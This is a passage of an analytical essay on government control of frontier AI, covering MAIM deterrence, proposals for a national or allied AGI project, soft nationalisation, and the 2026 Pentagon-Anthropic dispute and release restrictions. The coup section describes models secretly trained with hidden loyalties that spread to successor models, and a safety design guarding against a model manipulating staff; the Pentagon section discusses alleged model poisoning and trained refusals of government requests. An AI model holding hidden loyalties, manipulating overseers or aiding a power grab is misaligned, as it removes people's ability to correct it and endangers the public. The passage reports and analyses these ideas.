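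*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers how a rival would see a US government AI project. If the United States lost control of its AI, the damage could reach China. If it kept control, it might be able to dictate terms to China permanently. China would have a strong reason to sabotage the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage might begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. If each side expects this response, neither openly seeks dominance.

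Keeping such threats stable would take some cooperation. States would explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside. Companies could keep developing AI, but governments would track advanced chips and require protection for model weights, so the plan still gives security agencies a large role.

Hendrycks gives practical objections to a government project in a companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The project's data centres would be easy to find and expensive to protect against attack. Many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, and many others would not get a security clearance. Hendrycks would prioritise security against terrorists and disloyal employees over security against superpowers, because states can deter each other but cannot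 reliably deter terrorists.

The security of AI projects would therefore have to fall within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher point out that defences would need to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the model weights but weak enough for rival states to observe progress and interfere. Readers of Hendrycks's post added that a government could put its computers in a bunker, and that outsiders might be unable to distinguish a system catching up with ChatGPT from one about to transform AI research.

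*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, which it treats as a way to slow both sides down. But it doubts that sabotage could stop progress permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and states can only choose how carefully to manage it. Their reply gives a stronger reason to oppose an openly declared government project than to expect that the threats would stay under control.

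### Safety features for a single project

The idea of a government project had meanwhile gained official support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is wise.

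The government might not have to buy any companies. Under a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, it could make them accept contracts, and it could direct so many advanced chips to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features: rules for reporting danger, procedures for pausing, a board with binding authority, independent auditors and risk monitors, a unit to follow foreign projects, research into verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. An emergency channel would copy one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959.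 In its first year, that channel cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any technician who saw an immediate danger could have a training run stopped through a designated colleague. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior officials, and the board would make the final decision. Similarly, any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line.

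The board would also vote before and after the main training run, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave it new permissions. The project would need more than a simple majority to go ahead. Its technical teams would first have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough. Reactor designers, for instance, must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

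Nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects that the project would probably have to pause, and wants its leaders to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly. But a government that had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to keep going. This is the most serious difficulty with the design, because its safety depends on the leaders being willing to stop.

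Several features would also limit the project's leaders. Congress would give the board its legal authority, auditors would examine how the project handled risk, and employees could dispute decisions anonymously through a representative. The unit that follows foreign projects would also prepare for an attempted power grab from within. But all of these people would work inside one organisation, under a president whom they might need to restrain. The board could refuse to approve a training run, but it would have no AI of its own and would rely on others to enforce its decision.

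### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes spreading control among several governments and companies. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would lead a public-private partnership to carry out the largest training runs in highly secure facilities. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

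The main reward for joining would be access to the advanced chips needed to train and run frontier models. Under a separate agreement, countries without approved regulation of frontier AI could not import such chips. The United States would also need its partners, because the Netherlands supplies the machines that make the chips and Taiwan manufactures most of the best chips.

Belfield compared the partnership with private companies and a purely American project, ranking them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

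| Quality | Private companies | US national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgments, but they show that a person can share Aschenbrenner's view of security and reject his view of command. Belfield ranks the national project first for preventing theft and last for preventing misuse.

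Allies would limit American power mainly through what Belfield calls "voice" and "exit". Washington would make the decisions, but it would have to consult its partners, who could leave and take their money, chips or energy with them. A plan for a surprise attack would be harder to keep secret, so China might have less to fear. But exit is a limited threat. Belfield doubts that the allies could form a credible rival project, partly because East Asian governments depend on the United States for defence. Leaving would also achieve little once the project had built a model that no longer needed the allies' help.

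### The forecast of soft nationalisation

Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, other AI governance researchers predicted soft nationalisation instead of a single large project. They expected the US government to respond to each security concern by choosing from a range of policy levers, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. Their list covers thirteen areas, with mild and severe options in each. The table gives six examples.

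| Area | Mild option | Severe option | A precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Live data on key measures | Officials posted permanently inside companies | Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Management | Government advisers | Government approval or appointment of executives | The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size | The US pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous |
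| Customers | A list of major customers | A government agency as the only distributor | Federal management of uranium |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers | Travel limits on Manhattan Project scientists |
| Ownership | A stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Purchase of the whole company | The railway company Conrail in 1976 |

Different emergencies would call for different combinations of measures. If China and Saudi Arabia hired away leading researchers in 2027, Washington might restrict where researchers could work and travel. If China developed swarms of autonomous drones, Washington might put officials on company boards and make companies do more military work. The forecasters imagined a complete government takeover only in their most extreme example, a biotechnology start-up in 2035 whose AI could design viruses to kill particular ethnic groups.

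A start-up would be much easier to buy than Google. When the forecast appeared, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and the chip maker Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. Their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of their businesses, so the government could not easily take over the laboratories alone. The forecasters also thought that officials would hesitate to end the competition that had put American companies ahead, and that lesser measures would meet most security needs.

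Belfield adds that taking companies without paying the market price would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. Technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and much of that value depended on AI. A government that prevented them from profiting from AI could therefore damage the whole stock market. A project would also need the cooperation of AI employees, many of whom receive much of their pay in shares.

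Events so far have fitted the forecast of "soft nationalisation" better than Aschenbrenner's, since in 2026 the government intervened in who could use particular models while leaving the companies in private hands. But the term covers so much, from an ordinary contract to control of a company's board, that almost any government action would fit it, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture of willing contractors could too. The two forecasts differ most clearly on whether the leading companies will merge their frontier work into one project.

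### Would one project slow the race or prevent theft?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest examination of a merger. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would remove most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also restrain several separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety too, since companies examine each other's models and try to look more responsible than their rivals.

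A government project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 30 months and China in 36, a lead of six months. If pooling American chips cut the American time to 24 months, the lead would double, and the project could spend some of the extra time on safety. But if China responded by merging its own companies and finished in 28 months, the lead would shrink to four months. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and leaders who had justified it as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

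Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. In a hypothetical case where five companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent. A single project might do better even if spies concentrated on it and raised its risk to 30 per cent. But if the government instead helped the five companies halve their individual risks to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 23 per cent. Aschenbrenner's argument for government help with security therefore does not yet justify merging the companies. He would have to show that the government could protect one project well but not several.

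Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any single company has now, and no Western competitor could expose its mistakes or offer customers something better. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than several companies could. Rules might require it to share its technology, but without competitors, it could abandon those rules more easily than a company that had to sell its models to survive.

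Forethought also does not accept that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs would reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. The government could keep a leading developer from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. If the government chose a single project, it could limit that project to basic training and safety tests and let many companies adapt and sell the resulting models.

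Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure more than one project, or China might lack the chips to respond. The judgment also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from such an escape below 10 per cent, so they give more weight to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who thought loss of control much more likely, and believed one project would handle it better, could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a merger.

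### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the worry about dictatorship in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and enough of the public to go along. Coups often fail because some of these people refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without their help.

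An AI-enabled coup could happen in three ways. The head of a government or company might replace people with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. Someone might secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and that model might pass its loyalty on to models it helped build. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems.

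The argument undermines part of Aschenbrenner's case for government command. He trusts the state with superintelligence partly because generals refuse illegal orders, but that protection disappears if their forces are machines that obey one person. His remark that a chief executive would no longer need the company's staff applies equally to a president, who would no longer need soldiers.

Leaders of private companies could also stage a coup. With several developers, more people might try, but others with similar AI could detect or resist the attempt. A single project gives up that protection, so its safety would depend on its internal checks. The danger also depends on how far AI can replace people. A government that needs soldiers to guard its data centres and technicians to repair its robots still depends to some extent on their cooperation.

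### Securitisation as a self-fulfilling prophecy

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, written a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht objected to the claim that the security agencies are bound to take over. He argued that such predictions can cause what they predict. When prominent people say securitisation is coming, other researchers and lobbyists recast their proposals as security measures so that officials will listen. More money and attention then go to security, and fewer people ask whether the change is a good idea.

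Leicht also points out that established AI companies could gain exclusive relationships with the government that newcomers could not match, defence contractors could win long-lasting contracts, and safety campaigners could present their proposals in terms that a Republican administration might accept. These incentives do not show that the predictions are false, and Leicht allows that some people may talk about a government takeover simply to say that AI will be very important.

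He offers five reasons for caution:

- Secrecy would keep outside experts and voters from examining decisions.
- Companies and agencies that benefited would make the change hard to reverse.
- Other countries would get less access to AI, which might lead to conflict.
- Government control could drive away investors and weaken competition.
- A military race might involve more cutting of corners than a commercial one.

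Atomic energy partly supports his point about reversal, since Congress let companies own reactors but kept the born-secret rule.

Washington's interventions in 2026 made some of Leicht's evidence out of date. In March 2025 he could reasonably write that the US was not securitising AI very much, and that President Trump had presented a huge private investment in data centres as an economic success instead of a military one. The interventions do not settle whether he was right about the cause, since officials might have acted because of years of predictions, because new models could find and exploit security flaws, or for both reasons. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project came a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, which fits Leicht's theory but does not prove it.

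### Which premises could be checked

Whether the government would secure model weights better than companies is largely a question of fact. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and only level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable states. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached level 3. Trained teams could try to break into both company and government sites, and officials could compare the results without publishing the details. A fair comparison would include companies that receive government help, since that is the realistic alternative to a merger.

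Even a very secure government site might not keep model weights from foreign states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that this would take a level of security never seen before. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) also examines risks from hardware suppliers, software, power supplies and staff. A government project would face many of these risks too, because it would need the same chips and many of the same engineers. Inspectors could trace where the components come from, and officials could find out how many leading researchers would qualify for a clearance and agree to work under tight security.

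The measured American lead is also shorter than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought the leading companies would pull well ahead once they stopped publishing their methods, with open models following a couple of years behind. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is about three months behind. Theft could explain part of this, but so could independent research, copying from public services and the movement of staff. If competitors would close most of the gap without spying, better security would delay them less than he hoped. Unreleased models could, however, make the true lead longer.

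Predictions of China's reaction are harder to test before a project begins, although intelligence agencies could watch whether Beijing merges its laboratories or moves their computers underground. Researchers can also measure how much of a frontier company's work still needs people, which is relevant to the intelligence explosion and the coup argument. No test could show in advance whether a president with sole command of superintelligence would obey a board that ordered a halt.

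## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Until 2026, Americans arguing about state control of AI relied mostly on proposals and forecasts. In February 2026, the Department of War, usually called the Pentagon, tried to make Anthropic accept new terms for military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. The government's response led to two lawsuits, and the courts reached nearly opposite conclusions.

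### From contract to ultimatum

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But their terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

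In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from a data broker without a warrant. An AI system could read such records for millions of people, which officials could never do themselves, so lawful surveillance might be far more extensive than legislators had imagined.

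On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

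Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on social media. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Some agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

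Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What the three laws allow

The government threatened to use one law to make Anthropic supply Claude, and used two others to exclude it.

| Law | What the government may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
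| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work | Federal regulations generally let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | There must be a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and no less intrusive remedy |
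| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Bar a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts | There must be a risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product, and no less intrusive remedy. The supplier must get notice first unless the need is urgent |

The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were among its regular terms of sale. Even if the Pentagon had defeated that argument, it might have obtained only the existing Claude model, whose training also leads it to refuse some tasks. Ordering a company to train a different model goes well beyond ordering it to deliver one it already sells.

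The two supply chain laws are similar but define risk differently. Congress was worried about hackers and foreign suppliers when it passed § 3252, and the word "adversary" in that law suggests a hostile party. The phrase "any person" in § 4713 could cover an American company with no hostile intent.

Neither law lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from all business with a supplier, and the government conceded in court that Hegseth had no power to do so. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said that under § 3252 contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system under a general licence. Hegseth still had not withdrawn the much broader announcement when Lin ruled in August.

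### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to be filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims went to Judge Lin in San Francisco. Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled against all three on 27 August.

Michael had written a four-page memo to justify the designation, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before use. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that nothing suggested Anthropic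 would. Section 3252 was about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and the Pentagon had not explained why milder measures would fail. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, though Pentagon regulations assigned the assessment to a different official. But Lin rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

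In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, although it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war, and favoured the government.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Katsas found the procedure fair because the Pentagon had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and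 then let the company contest them.

The incidents behind this reasoning look less serious in Lin's account. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in it. Before the February announcements, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

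These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct a military operation, but better evidence that a model's training can produce refusals its user did not expect, which any commander would want to avoid. Every developer's models are somewhat unpredictable, though, and by Lin's account the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque AI models. If unpredictability and a loss of trust are enough to justify exclusion, an agency could exclude almost any AI company it quarrelled with. This is Anthropic's main objection in its request for a rehearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive.

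The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term because of the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only after that refusal. Hegseth's threat of the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, supports this explanation. However, news reports had already made the quarrel public, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason for distrust. The contract dispute could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. It does not explain well the order for contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic, which was not before the D.C. Circuit.

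The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that § 4713 did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the speech question. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading of the law, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points although Congress's own words describe different threats.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026) said in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had appeared by early December. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.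 For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, but it can sell to other agencies, and military contractors can use Claude in the rest of their business.

### The supplier's veto and the buyer's punishment

The Pentagon's case rests on the serious principle that the president and Congress, who answer to voters, should control the armed forces, rather than a company nobody elected. A company that makes missiles does not choose the targets. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If officers needed an exception during an attack, people could die while they tried to reach an executive. Congress can also pass limits on surveillance and weapons that bind every supplier, whereas a company can change its own limits whenever it likes. Axios' *Government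 doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

But a supplier has no veto over a buyer who can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Competition kept the Pentagon from depending on one company's approval and limited what Anthropic could achieve by refusing, since the military could look for a rival with fewer objections. The veto argument would be much stronger if one company's model had no close substitute, or if the Pentagon could not remove a model in time without endangering an operation.

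Anthropic's principle is that a company may refuse a contract term and lose no more than the contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) places the limit at the point where the government uses powers outside the disputed transaction to punish a refusal. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement, and few companies could refuse a contract term if it meant losing that much.

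These principles conflict less than the two sides' language suggests. The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude while Anthropic kept its other customers, which would have respected both principles. The difficult cases involve subcontractors. The Pentagon argued that if it only ended its own purchases, Claude would remain in products that other companies built for the Pentagon. It has a legitimate interest in knowing what those products contain. But Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to exclude a subcontractor, and that the Pentagon had not explained why they were inadequate.

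### Was this capture by the state?

The events of February suggest capture by the state, the reverse of David Sacks's earlier accusation that Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators. The best evidence for this reading is the threat to use the Defense Production Act. If the threat had succeeded, the government would have decided how its forces used Claude, over Anthropic's objections and without buying any shares in the company. Lin also concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and presumed that the intended audience was other AI companies and defence contractors.

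This kind of pressure can have effects beyond what the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might decide that giving up Claude is cheaper than keeping it away from every Pentagon project. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the dangers of AI.

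The opposing view, that this was ordinary procurement pressed too far, fits the negotiations well but not what followed. The Pentagon wanted the same wording in all its AI contracts, and big customers often insist on standard terms. Michael kept exchanging drafts with Amodei even after the formal designation, as someone seeking a better deal might. But as the legal blog Notice & Comment points out, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through normal procurement channels, and instead used a rarely invoked security law.

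The government's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The dispute is better described as an attempt to coerce Anthropic than as capture, because the company kept its ownership, its model weights and both restrictions.

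That outcome depended partly on Anthropic having a large civilian business and enough money to fight in two courts. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon might have had to sign. The courts also kept the harshest measures from taking full effect. Lin's first order came 27 days after the February announcements, so nobody learned what a lasting boycott would have done. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue that spring as proof that it had not suffered much, but Lin gave this little weight because the order was already protecting the company.

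The case is good evidence that the US government can put severe pressure on an AI company without owning it, and that courts may restrain some of that pressure. It is much weaker evidence about public ownership or a single government project. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms and sue because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. State laboratory managers who objected to the same uses could resign, but would probably have no contract to refuse and no other customers to support them.

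## Government control over who may use new models in 2026

The Pentagon and Anthropic had disputed how the government could use Claude. By June, officials were also deciding how other customers could use the newest models, though a company had imposed the first restriction of the year.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had an equally good tool. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes start-ups, IT contractors and allied governments looking through the list of partners and finding only a few American corporations. OpenAI soon restricted access to a similar model in much the same way.

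*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers had held models back before: OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared disinformation. But few businesses depended on GPT-2. In 2026, a software company without access to Mythos might miss a flaw in its own product that a competitor with access could find.

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop and spread as fast as possible, criticised Anthropic for shutting out start-ups. In effect, they accused it of private enclosure, because a company was choosing who could use a powerful tool. Leicht agrees that such restrictions harm innovation but does not blame Anthropic, because he thinks similar pressures affect every leading developer. Criminals may misuse an openly sold model, and rivals can train cheaper models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Frontier models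 also need scarce chips, so serving one more customer leaves less capacity for the others. The chip shortage explains high prices better than it explains a hand-picked list of partners, but the security reasons apply to both companies.

Leicht expected the government to turn the companies' choice into a general rule. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department already had similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing a model did not give officials a say in who could use it, but an executive order in June moved toward giving them one.

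### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer systems, but one section covers new AI models whose hacking and related abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI. Because the threshold applies only to cyber abilities, a model could be very good at designing biological viruses and still not be covered.

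Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model next. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before its public release, so the public may wait more than 30 days after the government gets access. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days, according to The Washington Times (2026).

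The order's licensing clause, as published by the White House, reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The section therefore creates no new power to license models, but it leaves alone any powers that agencies have under other laws, which another clause expressly preserves. Axios later paraphrased an official as saying that the order bars mandatory licensing, which goes further than the text. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of these existing powers.

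Voluntary review also has practical weaknesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A major developer could decline to take part, or 30 days could be too short to find a serious problem. Storing sensitive details about the most advanced models on government computers would also give hackers a new target.

### The Fable 5 directive

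On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. The directive could apply to people in California because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from every customer, including Americans.

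The government was worried about a reported weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models already had the abilities at issue, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. But the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a transparent and fair process set out in law.

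The models came back in stages:

- On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to government-approved users, while the public had to wait for the more restricted version.

Anthropic made concessions. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added a stricter filter that also blocks harmless programming requests more often. For future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government expanded access before release, staff to help with testing and significant computing power. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had found both the old and the new safeguards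 extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the government's own experts gave it little reason to think the original safeguards were unusually weak.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the measure the department dropped as a "licence requirement". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Lutnick, a cabinet member, announced this approval of a commercial model less than a month after the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

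### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next models, the GPT-5.6 series. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that the administration would approve the customers case by case.

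CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* had described the preview as a short-term step that should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

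A White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). No known order stopped OpenAI from launching earlier. But the government had just forced a competitor's product off the market within three days of its release, and OpenAI could not be sure of different treatment if it refused.

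The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. In one respect it is worse for companies than an ordinary licence, because an applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, can expect a formal decision and may be able to appeal. OpenAI received a request and went through a series of meetings, but had no published standard to meet.

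### The framework the White House would not publish

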